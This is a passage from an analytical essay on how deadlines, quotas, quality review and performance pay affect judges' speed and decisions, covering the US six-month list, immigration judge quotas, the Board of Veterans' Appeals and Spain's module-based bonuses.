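Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that judges resolved the matters most exposed to the list about 14% faster than the least exposed. The data cover about 476,000 motions for summary judgment from 2005 to 2014. These motions ask a judge to decide a claim without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), gives an average wait of 5.4 months. An extra six months before the deadline lengthened that average by only about 0.8 months, because judges decide most motions well before either deadline.

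The speed result holds up in most of the checks in *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*. Comparing only motions filed within a week of the cut-off gives almost the same answer as comparing those filed within seven weeks. Fake cut-offs, a month or two away from the real ones, produced no clear effect in three of four tests and a smaller effect in the opposite direction in the fourth. The biggest weakness is that the ruling date was unknown for nearly half the motions. When Petkun filled the gaps with the date the case closed, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 months and became too imprecise to rely on.

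The 14% figure compares a near deadline with a distant one. To estimate what would happen without the list, Petkun used a bunching analysis, which measures how many rulings pile up just before a deadline and when judges would otherwise have issued them. The estimated time saved across all motions is about 4%, or roughly a week per motion. This calculation assumes that judges more or less ignore a deadline 13 months away, so the true saving is larger if they don't.

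A rough check using the 2025 appendix gives a similar figure. Each extra month before the deadline adds about 0.1 months to the time a motion is pending. The average motion has about 10 months before its deadline, three fewer than the maximum, so the list should reduce its time pending by about 0.3 months, or 5%.

Younger, female and non-white judges responded more strongly. Younger judges may have more hope of promotion. Women and non-white judges may expect harsher criticism for the same delay. That is a guess, but it would fit the biased ratings found in surveys of state judges.

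### Whether faster rulings are worse

According to the published abstract, delays later in the case cancelled out part of the time saved, and appeal courts were more likely to reverse the matters most exposed to the list.

Earlier versions of the study give reason for caution about the rise in reversals. The main text of *Nudges for Judges*, from 2021, called the evidence on quality mixed and the rise in reversals only marginally significant. Its appendix looked at motions filed by defendants. About 27% led to an appeal, and of those the appeal court affirmed 45% and reversed 7%, while the rest presumably ended some other way, such as a settlement. When judges had six more months before the deadline, appeal courts affirmed 5 to 7.5 percentage points more of the appealed cases, but most estimates of the change in reversals were close to zero. The 2025 appendix, which covers motions from both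 sides, puts the increase in affirmances at about 3 to 4 points in most versions of the analysis.

There is fairly good evidence that deadline pressure makes rulings less likely to be affirmed, and weaker evidence that it makes them more likely to be reversed. A failure to affirm is not always a sign of error. For example, the winner may settle during the appeal if the losing side's case looks stronger.

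The other major study is de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman's *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (2020). It combines records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 with a hand-coded sample of 758 summary judgment motions. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each list. The average motion took 10 to 30 fewer days, but motions with the least pressing deadlines took longer.

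That delay occurs because, once a motion has appeared on the March list, finishing it in April brings judges no more credit than finishing it in September. According to a Jotwell review of a 2018 draft, judges left about a fifth of the motions that had missed the March deadline until about three weeks before the September deadline. The requirement to list three-year-old cases didn't speed up closures, probably because judges already finish most cases within three years.

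De Figueiredo and colleagues describe their evidence on errors as "suggestive". In the draft, cases that judges closed in list weeks were 40% more likely to be sent back by an appeal court. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 5%, for example, would become 7%. The comparison is also flawed because judges may leave their hardest cases until the last week, and appeal courts would send more of those back even if nobody had rushed. Using filing dates avoids this problem.

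Both studies found that the list makes judges faster and that much of the extra work comes at the last minute. They differ on whether it also shifts rulings towards defendants. The 2018 draft found that eligible motions decided near the deadline were 18% more likely to go in defendants' favour. *Nudges for Judges* reproduced a shift towards defendants with a simple statistical model, but the shift was not robust when the comparison was limited to motions filed close to the cut-off. The larger study deserves more weight on this point.

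### Why a deadline can reduce care, and what the speed costs

Besides the two-task model of speed and fairness, the appendix to *Nudges for Judges* contains a model of timing, in which a judge can work on a ruling for one period or two. A judge who works into the second period appears on the list, which lowers the judge's utility by B.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose total effort E on the ruling is worth 3E − ½E² to the judge, and the burden of effort e in any one period is ½e². With two periods available, the judge does best by putting in 1 unit in each, for a net benefit of 3. With only one period, the best choice is 1.5 units, for a net benefit of 2.25. The judge will therefore stop early whenever B is more than the difference, 0.75. In that case the judge works harder before the deadline than without one (1.5 units instead of 1), but the ruling gets a quarter less work in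 total.

Petkun's full model adds procrastination, which is common enough to make deadlines attractive. Even in this model, judges who finish early to stay off the list never put in more total effort than they would have otherwise, and may put in less.

The estimates also allow a rough comparison between the waiting time saved and the number of judgments no longer affirmed. If 1,000 motions each had a deadline six months earlier, the figures in the appendices imply that litigants would wait about 800 fewer months in total. If 27% of the motions lead to appeals, and the share affirmed falls by 3 to 4 percentage points, then appeal courts would not affirm 8 to 11 judgments that they would otherwise have affirmed. Litigants as a group would therefore save roughly 70 to 100 months of waiting for each such judgment.

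That might be an acceptable trade-off in a routine contract dispute, where delay is expensive and the parties can insure against a bad result. It looks much worse for a prisoner's claim of mistreatment. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that nobody appeals, and it counts the whole initial saving even though later delays cancel part of it.

According to Jotwell, de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman concluded that the list's costs exceed its benefits and wanted Congress to abolish it. Their second choice was to publish each judge's average or median time. This would remove the sudden jump in pressure at one date and the reward for neglecting a motion that is already late. It would reduce metric-chasing but not end it, because judges could still improve an average by ruling on easy motions first.

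### A quota for judges who can lose their jobs

Immigration judges decide whether the government may remove a person from the United States. They are supposed to exercise independent judgment, but they are not part of the judiciary. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review, a branch of the Justice Department, and ultimately report to the attorney general.

In October 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions introduced a performance plan that required each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year, or nearly three every working day. Judges also had to have fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back by higher bodies to be decided again. A judge who missed these goals could be rated "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory", which could block a promotion or help to justify a dismissal.

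The department had a serious problem, because pending immigration cases had risen from under 200,000 in 2008 to well over 400,000 in 2015 and were still rising. In June 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended performance measures for the immigration courts, including goals for completing cases. James McHenry, who ran the courts, argued that such goals were common and well established. But he also wrote that the measures would help the courts deal with their caseload "in support of the principles established by the Attorney General".

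The judges' union, the National Association of Immigration Judges, objected that a judge whose job depends on speed has a personal stake in refusing someone more time to find a lawyer or gather evidence. Other critics thought the administration was using the backlog as a pretext to increase deportations. One former immigration judge said of the plan, "You know the boss wants removal orders, not grants." The union wanted Congress to move the courts out of the Justice Department.

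The remand limit probably pushed judges in the same direction as the quota, although it looks like protection against careless work. Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues point out in *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging* that judges could expect removal orders to survive review more often than decisions in favour of immigrants, because judges chosen by the Trump administration held most of the seats on the appeal board. A removal order against someone who had missed a hearing was safer still, because the person cannot appeal against it directly. Such an order also ends the case quickly, so issuing more of them could help a judge meet both the quota and the remand limit.

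### What immigration judges did under the quota

Blasingame and colleagues studied 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before the quota began and the year after. Orders against people who were absent rose from 13.4% to 18.3% of hearings. Removal orders on the merits, which a judge makes after considering the person's case, rose from 30.7% to 38.8% of cases.

The quota didn't cause all of that increase. The mix of cases changes from year to year, and judges order removal more often for people of some nationalities and for people without lawyers. The researchers therefore matched each decision made under the quota with earlier decisions by the same judge, in the same place, in cases with the same recorded characteristics. These included the person's nationality and language, and whether they had a lawyer, were seeking asylum or were in custody.

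After matching, the estimated effect fell to about 1 percentage point for orders against absent people and 2.2 points for orders on the merits, roughly a fifth and a quarter of the raw increases. The researchers estimated that this still meant about 5,000 additional orders against absent people and nearly 7,000 on the merits in the first year.

Some judges moved much more than others.

| Group of judges | Change in orders against absent people (points) | Change in removal orders on the merits (points) |
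|---|---|---|
| All judges | +1 | +2.2 |
| Democrats | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| Women | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Former legal aid lawyers | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| No career in immigration enforcement | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Republicans | No clear change | No clear change |

Earlier research had found that most of the groups whose decisions changed were already less inclined to order removal. Latino judges changed the most, by 7 and 10 points, but the matched data included so few of them that the researchers advise caution. Former prosecutors and judges with military service also issued more removal orders against absent people, although the researchers had expected them to have little reason to change.

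Judges who disagreed with the administration moved towards the results it wanted. This fits conformity better than a simple speed-up, which one might expect to affect Democrats and Republicans similarly. Alternatively, these judges may have been slower because they gave people more time, so the demand for speed affected them most. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and both may be true.

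### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The six-month list lets researchers compare motions that judges handled during the same months under different deadlines. The quota applied to every immigration judge at once, so Blasingame and colleagues had to compare the same judges before and after it took effect. This design, called an interrupted time series, identifies the effect of a policy only if nothing else that mattered changed at about the same time.

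The administration was hostile to immigration throughout the period, and removal orders were already rising before the quota. In June 2018, Sessions also narrowed the grounds on which victims of domestic or gang violence could win asylum. A judge who refused more asylum claims in 2019 may have been following that ruling rather than responding to the quota.

The researchers tried to deal with this by shortening the comparison to as little as the two months on either side of 1 October 2018, and removal orders still rose clearly. The June ruling applied throughout that shorter period, so it is a less likely explanation. They also repeated the analysis with false start dates for the quota, and the real date consistently gave the largest effect. This is good evidence that something happened in October 2018, and the quota is the obvious candidate. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because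 matching can't account for anything missing from the records, such as how convincing a witness was. Some judges may also have changed their behaviour when the department announced the plan in the spring, which would make the measured effect too small.

The study leaves out judges who quit, so new appointments can't explain its results. But if the judges who most disliked the quota resigned, the study misses part of the quota's effect on the courts. Press reports suggest that at least a handful of judges did resign because of administration policies.

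The study also doesn't measure whether the additional orders were correct. A supporter of the quota could argue that lenient judges had been ignoring the law and that the pressure corrected them. The figures don't rule this out, but the rise in orders against absent people makes it less plausible, since a person may miss a hearing because of illness or a letter sent to an old address. These orders rose by 2 points for people without lawyers, twice the average increase.

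Earlier attempts to speed up immigration judges were gentler. The department set goals without penalties and sent all the judges emails that praised fast work and listed each judge's completion rate by name. Blasingame and colleagues argue that these efforts lacked the "teeth" to change behaviour widely. The six-month list shows that publishing judges' names can be enough to change their timing, even without a threat. The quota added a threat from an employer with a known preference about case outcomes, and the outcomes changed too.

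### Unusual results as a sign of bias

The Biden administration dropped the individual quotas in October 2021. It tried to reduce the backlog by having government lawyers focus on certain cases and ask judges to dismiss others. Nobody has shown whether the judges who changed their behavior under the quotas later changed it back. The pandemic, which shut many courts in March 2020, would make that hard to measure.

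In August 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the immigration courts' leadership issued a memo on impartiality that treated "statistically improbable outcome metrics" as a possible sign that a judge was biased. The memo included caveats, but a judge who reads it learns that an unusual rate of decisions for one side may attract attention from an employer with strong views about which side should win.

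Outlier statistics can help managers notice probable errors they would otherwise miss. If one judge grants asylum in 5% of cases and a colleague in the same court grants it in 80% of very similar cases, at least one of them is probably getting many cases wrong.

However, chance alone produces some unusual results. If 600 perfectly fair judges each decided 100 comparable cases in which the right answer is a grant 40% of the time, the standard deviation of a judge's grant rate would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 points. Roughly 95% of the judges would have rates between 30% and 50%, and about 30 would fall outside that range. If the department used a stricter threshold and flagged only results with a one-in-a-thousand probability, it would expect to flag fewer than one of the 600 by chance.

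Differences in caseload are harder to handle. A judge at a detention centre hears different cases from a judge in New York, and grant rates vary by nationality and by whether people have lawyers. A grant rate that would be very unlikely for the average caseload can therefore be ordinary for the cases a judge heard. The kind of matching Blasingame and colleagues used would help, but chance affects rates more when the groups of matched cases are small.

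Even a perfect adjustment would show only that a judge differs from colleagues, not who is right, and pressure may have shifted the average. Suppose a judge ordered removal in 30% of cases both before and after the 2018 quota, while the rate among colleagues rose from 31% to 39%. The judge would now look like an outlier without having changed. If the department then investigated outliers, it would suspect the judges who resisted the pressure rather than those who gave in.

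Judges can also avoid scrutiny by moving their results towards the average without becoming more accurate, which gives them a direct incentive to conform. It would be safer to use the same statistic to select cases from outlying judges for an independent reader, along with an equal number from judges whose rates are unremarkable. The reader could then find out whether the outliers make more mistakes, without needing to know which judge decided which case.

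### Targets for a court instead of a judge

In September 2025 the immigration courts' leadership set new performance targets for courts rather than individual judges. The difference could matter a good deal when a judge spends three extra days on a difficult case and so completes about eight fewer cases. Under the old individual quota of 700 cases a year, that is more than 1% of the requirement and could decide the judge's rating. In a court of 20 judges with a target of 14,000 cases a year, or 700 each, it would be about 0.06% of the target.

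A target shared by a court's judges weakens the reward for rushing any one decision. It also lets the court divide its work sensibly, with some judges taking long, complicated cases while others clear routine ones. An individual quota penalises whoever gets the complicated cases, unless the rules give those cases extra credit.

The usual objection to shared targets is that they let people do less and rely on their colleagues' work. This is a real drawback if the main problem is idleness, but it matters less if judges are already working hard and the backlog comes from too many cases and too few judges.

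A more serious worry is that a target for the whole court may become a target for each judge. The department has each judge's figures, and a supervisor responsible for the court's total can easily work out who is below average. Whether a court target protects decisional independence depends on what supervisors are allowed to do with the individual figures, so a rule keeping those figures out of appraisals would do more to protect it than the wording of the target would.

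### Dismissals and the court cases over them

Judges fear more than written targets. In 2025 the Justice Department dismissed dozens of immigration judges, often without giving a reason. Some were at the end of a trial period, when employees have the least protection, and others had served for years.

Several immigration judges have fought their dismissals. Tania Nemer, whom the Justice Department dismissed from an immigration court in Ohio in February 2025, sued that December, alleging that it had removed her because of her sex, national origin and political activity. The department has relied on the president's constitutional power to remove executive branch officials. If that power is strong enough to override the laws against discrimination at work, it would presumably also override weaker job protections for other judges.

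Unexplained dismissals can influence judges in ways that a quota doesn't. A judge under the 2018 plan knew the numbers to reach, and could in principle complete 700 cases while ruling for as many immigrants as before. A judge who sees colleagues dismissed without explanation has to guess what the department dislikes. Grant rates are an obvious guess, particularly after a memo about improbable outcomes, and the safest response is to rule as the department seems to want. This is an inference from the judges' incentives, and testing it would require comparing judges' decisions before and after colleagues in their own courts lost their jobs, much as Blasingame and colleagues compared decisions before and after the quota.

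## Random quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

Deadlines and quotas measure how fast judges work, but assessing whether their rulings are right requires reading them. Since 1998, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals has had lawyers check and score a random sample of its judges' decisions. Because the sample is random, researchers could make a randomised comparison of decisions with and without a check, which is rare in this field.

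The Board belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its judges hear appeals from veterans who think the department wrongly refused them a benefit, usually a disability payment. One file can run to thousands of pages. A veteran who loses can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department. The court can affirm the decision, reverse it or send it back (remand it). It rarely reverses and very often remands.

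### From draft to memo

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied the programme as it ran from 2003 to 2016. The Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of full-time staff attorneys read them for legal errors. When they found one, they sent a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it became final.

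*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a later version of the scheme in more detail. Reviewers used checklists to examine about 300 drafts a month. To respect judges' discretion, they looked only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". Reviewers raised suspected errors at a team meeting, and the judge heard about an error only if both the team's chief and most of the team agreed. The judge could then fix the error, leave it, or ask for reconsideration within five working days. The Board's chief counsel ruled on such requests, but the judge still made the final decision.

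The Board published the share of sampled drafts without an error as its accuracy rate. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers read 1,779 drafts from cases under the newer of two sets of appeal rules and found errors in 144, an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

### A randomised test of the memos

The Board selected drafts for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts come from the same judges in the same months and, apart from the review, differ only by chance. Comparing the two groups therefore gives stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison for the immigration judges' quota. If the Board had sent only its weakest drafts for review, veterans might have appealed those more often than the rest even if the review helped.

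Using internal records on nearly 600,000 cases, Ho and colleagues found that the review had "no appreciable effects" on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded cases, although reducing remands was one of the programme's stated goals.

Even a study with a large sample can miss a small benefit, so it matters how small an effect the researchers could have detected. If the Board reviewed 5% of the cases, the reviewed group had nearly 30,000. Suppose veterans appeal 10% of decisions and the court remands three-quarters of those, so that 75 decisions in every 1,000 come back. With 30,000 cases, chance would move that rate by only about 3 per 1,000 in either direction.

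An accuracy rate of 94% corresponds to memos on 60 of every 1,000 drafts. If judges fixed all 60, and those drafts were no more likely than others to be remanded, the corrections would prevent four or five remands out of 75. The researchers could probably have detected even an effect that small, so the memos seem to have achieved less. The calculation is rough because it treats all decisions as equally open to appeal, but it shows that a review that finds few errors can do little good, however well judges respond.

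Judges may also have ignored the memos. Curda found that, as late as 2023, the Board didn't track whether they corrected the errors.

The experiment compared reviewed with unreviewed decisions, so it would miss any improvement shared by both. The chance of a review could have made judges more careful with every draft, and training based on the reviewers' findings could have improved all their decisions. However, the court's record shows little sign of a general improvement. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the court remanded or reversed, at least in part, about 67% of the appeals it decided on the merits in 1999 and 2000. Curda, using a slightly different count, puts remands at over 80% of appealed cases from 2019 to 2022.

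### Accurate decisions that came back

For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, in which SIEPR, Ho's institute at Stanford, describes the study.

The two figures are based on different decisions and different standards, so they don't show that the real accuracy rate was about 25%.

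| | Board's reviewers | Veterans court |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions examined | A random sample of all drafts | Only those that veterans appeal |
| What counts as a fault | An undebatable error | Often an inadequate explanation |
| Who usually decides | The review team and its chief | Lawyers for both sides, by agreement |

The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended its record at a 2023 hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024). He said that veterans leave more than 92% of the Board's decisions unappealed, and that the cases reaching the court are a "very select class" in which the Board's judge couldn't find a way to say yes. In about 78% of appeals, the lawyers agree to a remand and the case returns to the Board before any court judge has seen it. Arnold also said that private lawyers collect $45 million to $50 million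 a year in fees, almost all for remanded cases, and that few veterans end up with higher payments.

Some of this is convincing, since a veteran who wins has no reason to appeal and a lawyer will prefer cases with a visible flaw. But the department's own lawyers have to agree to these settlements, and court officials told GAO that in an agreed remand the department generally admits that it made an error or needs more information. The two sides also disagree about how much remands help veterans. At the hearing, Congressman Scott Franklin said that something later changed in 69% of remanded cases. Arnold objected that some of those changes came three years later, on different evidence.

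Remands are also an imperfect measure of error. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, argue that the court remands so many cases because it has misread basic administrative law. Ames once ran the Board's quality review office and is one of Ho's co-authors, so at least one of the programme's evaluators doesn't take every remand as proof of a bad decision.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two figures can be reconciled. Suppose reviewers pass 940 of 1,000 drafts and fail 60, veterans appeal 94 of those that passed, and the court sends back 70. The reviewers or the court have then found fault with 130 decisions, so at most 87% were sound. The share is that high only if the 846 decisions that passed and were not appealed had no faults. No court has reviewed those, and a veteran may accept a flawed refusal because an appeal takes years.

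A better comparison uses decisions that both the reviewers and the court examined. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and David Marcus report that the reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. The choice of which cases to appeal can't explain that gap, since the cases are identical. Either the reviewers applied a much more forgiving standard, or the court applied an unreasonably strict one.

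The accuracy rate was a poor guide for Congress. The Board increased its output by 62% between 2017 and 2018, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288, and still reported 94% accuracy. About 100 staff attorneys had told congressional committees in 2017 that higher production quotas were leading to inaccurate decisions, and one judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Quality may still have held up, but a measure that misses most defective reasoning would probably stay near 94% even if judges' reasoning got worse.

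### Why the standard was so lenient

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was ineffective "likely by design". The same attorneys were supposed to correct errors and to produce a number that made the Board look good. Each additional error they recorded would help a veteran but lower the published accuracy rate. The Board used that rate in its dealings with Congress, and according to SIEPR it could affect the Board's funding. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write that the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress. Ames later said that the office's talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

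Here the employer was chasing the metric. The Board controlled what counted as an error, so it could raise the score without the judges doing anything.

The Board's explanation for its lenient standard is that it protects judges' decisional independence. In an example the Board supplied for GAO's 2002 report, a veteran says in one statement that he hurt his back in service in 1951, and in another that it was 1953. The judge thinks the discrepancy makes the story less believable, while the reviewer thinks it is trivial. If the reviewer could score this as an error, judges would have a reason to weigh evidence the way reviewers do. The Board therefore told reviewers not to record an error when reasonable people could disagree.

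The history also gives some support to the Board, which narrowed its definition of error at least partly on the advice of an outside auditor, GAO. In 2001 the Board failed drafts for format faults, including spelling and grammar, and reported 87% accuracy, short of its target. GAO complained that the Board was understating its accuracy, which would have been 92% without the format faults. It advised the Board to count only errors likely to lead the court to reverse or remand, and the department agreed to count only substantive errors.

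The reviewers' later results don't fit GAO's advice. Inadequate explanation accounts for about three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for remands, so an error count based on the court's remands should have included many inadequate explanations. Flagging a bad explanation is also less of a threat to independence than questioning a verdict, since the judge can keep the result and explain it better. Board officials reply that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, which leaves the court free to remand almost anything. That makes any given remand harder to predict, though in 2017 the Board studied remands in one specialised area and trained its judges to handle it differently.

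Judges could also decline any correction, which gave them a good deal of protection. If the Board worried that even a non-binding error count might sway them, it could have recorded debatable faults for the agency as a whole, without naming judges. Another agency in the department began collecting such cases in its database around 2002 without counting them as errors. The Board's reviewers sent their doubts to the judge but didn't record them in the Board's database.

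Protecting discretion is a good reason not to score judgment calls, but it doesn't justify calling a score of everything else "accuracy". The conflict of interest better explains that label. It is harder to establish whether officials meant to mislead anyone, and Ames, as a former insider, is unusually well informed but not a neutral witness. Even an honest agency would find it hard to adopt a stricter definition that would make its own results look worse.

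### What the auditors found in 2023

GAO's later audit suggests that carelessness played a part too. According to Curda, the Board had no written method for calculating its accuracy rate. One official chose the data and calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020, and when GAO tried to reproduce the rates for those years from reconstructed data, the results didn't match. The Board also supplied two versions of its 2020 error list, one with 208 entries and one with 199, and couldn't explain the difference.

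The Board had learned little from the data it did have. Errors about its jurisdiction fell from about 20% of all errors in 2021 to 4% in 2022, and officials didn't know why. The most common error was sending a case back to the department's claims staff unnecessarily, which made up 31% of errors over three years. Officials suspected that judges were applying old rules because they believed this helped veterans, but hadn't formally studied it. They also hadn't analysed why the court remanded about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

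Judges and attorneys in GAO's discussion groups mostly found the memos and training helpful. Some preferred an unofficial blog that staff had started about new rulings, because it was quicker and more detailed.

### The dispute over measuring consistency

GAO made four recommendations, and the Board rejected only the one to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike. Officials said it would be wrong to "force consistency" on independent judges, and that different facts should lead to different results under the law.

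GAO replied that it wanted the Board to measure variation, which the Board could do without removing it. If one judge grants far more claims for a certain disease than colleagues do, the judge may have misread a precedent, and training could fix that. The Social Security Administration, which also employs judges to decide disability claims, has mapped errors across its judges to see whether a mistake was common or limited to one judge. It also gave judges a tool for comparing their own figures with those of their office, their region and the country.

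The Board's fear has some basis. The immigration courts' 2025 memo on "statistically improbable" outcomes shows how an employer can turn a comparison between judges into a warning. The Board's position would be more persuasive if it used no numbers to evaluate individual judges, but it told GAO that it considers how many decisions each judge issues. A judge there can already get a worse evaluation for being slow, so independence isn't a reason to avoid measurement altogether.

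GAO had suggested a safer method in 2002. The department could write hypothetical claims, give the same ones to many decision-makers and see how much the answers varied. Differences in caseload would not affect the results, and the department would not have to scrutinize anyone's real rulings. The claims would resemble gold questions for AI raters, except that nobody would need to decide the right answer in advance. If the Board also kept the answers anonymous, it could learn which rules confuse its judges without giving any of them a reason to conform. The department agreed that consistency mattered, but proposed training and better communication instead of measurement.

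### Changes since the audit

The Board has fixed much of the bookkeeping. According to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), it adopted a written procedure in December 2024, and an official from its budget office now certifies the calculation. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which better describes a count of undebatable errors.

Judges now have 10 days to respond to each error memo and say whether they will make the correction. The Board uses their answers to calculate a "compliance rate", which officials say has been high. This is an improvement, because the Board previously did not know what happened to its memos. But the rate is based on what judges say they will do, and a judge who rejects a mistaken memo lowers it as much as one who neglects to make a valid correction. If managers treat a high rate as a goal, judges will have less reason to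 dispute a memo they think is wrong. They rarely did so before, at about one request for reconsideration a month. The Board should count reasoned objections separately and report how often the reviewers turn out to be mistaken.

The Board also sends judges a monthly report of their own decisions that the court remanded, and says that remanded cases now return automatically to the judge who signed them. Judges can therefore see the problems the court found, including the weak explanations that the reviewers tended to miss. GAO has closed its recommendations on the calculation and on tracking corrections. Its recommendations on the causes of errors and on consistency were still open in its 2025 updates, though the Board had hired a consultant to work on the causes.

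A House bill from June 2025 would go further by requiring the Board to count errors in decisions that the court remands and to identify trends for each judge, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Including remands would make it harder for the Board to grade itself leniently. Tracking them by judge could also encourage judges to write defensively, or to grant doubtful claims, since veterans don't appeal when they win. WTFVote's *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025* (2025) lists a subcommittee hearing in June 2025 as the bill's latest step. A narrower bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6698* (2025), which a House committee approved in May 2026, would require the Board's annual report to identify the factors behind remands and delays.

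## Output targets for judges in Spain and Germany

Spain gave each kind of judicial work its own value, rather than setting a flat quota of cases like the US immigration courts, and tied part of each judge's pay to their total. In Germany, a court president compared a judge with the average of his colleagues and told him to catch up. The two sides then litigated for eight years over whether a supervisor may do that.

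### How Spain put a value on each ruling

Spain's judges have their own governing body, the General Council of the Judiciary. By 2003 it already had a system of *módulos*, or modules, each of which is the amount of work credited for one task, such as a particular type of judgment. Adding up a judge's modules and dividing by a benchmark gives a score:

R = (n1m1 + n2m2 + …) / T

Here n1 is the number of rulings of the first type, m1 is the module for that type, and T is the benchmark for the judge's post. A score of 1 means the judge produced exactly the expected amount.

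Spain's pay law of 2003, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2003), tied judges' pay to their output in the previous half-year. Every six months the judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, had to certify to the Justice Ministry which judges had met their targets. In December the council adopted the detailed rules, *Reglamento núm. 2/2003* (Consejo General del Poder Judicial, 2003), under which every judicial post had a target.

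*Performance Pay and Judicial Production* (Bagues and Esteve-Volart, 2017) reports that from 2004, Spanish judges who beat the benchmark by 20% received a 5% bonus. A judge with a salary of €60,000, for example, would gain €3,000 by earning the bonus all year. Doménech Pascual, in *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones* ("The pernicious influence of pay"), describes a salary cut for judges who fell below 80% of the standard.

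The law's drafters argued that judges would stay independent because the council, not the ministry, certified the results. That does protect judges from a minister who wants particular rulings. But the credit system can still influence them, since any judge can see which kinds of work earn the most credit for the least time.

### What the bonus did to output

Bagues and Esteve-Volart found that more judges passed the 120% threshold after the scheme began and that average output rose. But the most productive judges cut their output significantly. The two economists consider this drop consistent with a loss of intrinsic motivation, meaning that judges who had worked hard for its own sake did so less once the council tied pay to output.

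How the bonus is structured probably matters too. A judge at 118% of the target gains 5% of salary by doing slightly more, while one who climbs from 90% to 110% gains nothing. A judge at 150% can do a fifth less work and still reach the 120% threshold. But such judges produced that much before the bonus existed, so the bonus alone gave them no reason to slow down. Something else must have changed, perhaps their motivation or their idea of how much work is enough now that there was an official number.

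Some of the fall could also be a statistical effect. If researchers select top performers by their output in one period, those judges will on average do less well in the next, whatever happens to their pay. To separate this from the effect of the scheme, researchers would need to know how far earlier groups of top performers fell back when no scheme was starting.

If motivation did fall, care may have suffered as well as output. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, if a judge's satisfaction from each task drops from 1 to 0.8, and the judge is far enough above the threshold to gain nothing from further output, effort on each task falls from 0.67 to 0.53. The council would see only the drop in output.

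Bagues and Esteve-Volart's findings concern how much judges produced. The evidence of harm to the quality of judging comes from Doménech Pascual, who reports that some judges gamed the scheme at the expense of due process. He explains this with a theoretical model, supported by some empirical evidence, and concludes that Spain shouldn't pay judges this way. His account shows that gaming happened, but it's weaker evidence of how many judges did it.

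### How points can favour the wrong cases

An example with invented numbers shows what a judge could gain. Suppose the half-year benchmark is 800 points, roughly one per hour of work, and the council credits four kinds of work as follows.

| Work | Points | Hours it really takes | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment when the defendant never responds | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary contested judgment | 10 | 10 | 1 |
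| Settlement the judge helps to negotiate | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Hard contested judgment | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |

A conscientious judge works 800 hours and finishes 120 undefended cases, 40 ordinary ones, ten settlements and eight hard cases. That comes to 760 points, or 95% of the benchmark, and the judge gets no bonus.

Suppose the judge instead puts off the eight hard cases and spends the 200 hours on 100 more undefended cases and ten more ordinary ones. The total rises to 980 points, or 122.5%. The judge earns the bonus without working longer, while the people in the eight hard cases are still waiting.

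The targets discourage settlements in a similar way. Helping two parties to agree takes eight hours and earns 4 points, while letting the talks fail and writing a judgment takes ten hours and earns 10. The judge therefore earns more points per hour by letting the talks fail, even when both parties would have preferred to settle.

The council could correct some of this by raising the value of settlements, but the problem of hard cases is more difficult to fix. A module has to be an average for its type of case, so within any type, easy cases earn more credit for the time they take than hard ones. Adding more types would only narrow the gap, and crediting the hours a judge actually spent would close it but reward slow work.

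### The Supreme Court and the measures that followed

On 3 March 2006 the Supreme Court annulled the council's pay regulation in a case brought by a judges' association, the Asociación Profesional de la Magistratura (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia de 3 de marzo de 2006*, 2006). The decision removed the council's detailed rules but not the 2003 law behind them, whose consolidated text still has a chapter on variable pay.

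The council later drew up a new model for measuring the workload of courts, which the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) also annulled in its *Sentencia de 9 de octubre de 2014* (2014). The model was in substance a regulation, and the dispute was partly about the hearing that interested parties, including the Justice Ministry, should have had. The court's *Sentencia núm. 455/2021* (2021) annulled a measure challenged by another association, Foro Judicial Independiente, because judges' associations had been left out of preparing it.

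The 2014 and 2021 cases show that a workload measure can fail because of who helped set it, even if its numbers are sound. Consulting judges is also useful in practice, because they know which kinds of case take longer than the official value allows.

Spain's council manages judges' workload for discipline, health and pay, and one number can't easily serve all three. For example, if 100% of the benchmark were also the most work a judge could safely do, a bonus at 120% would pay judges to exceed the safe limit by a fifth.

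### The "slow judge" of Karlsruhe

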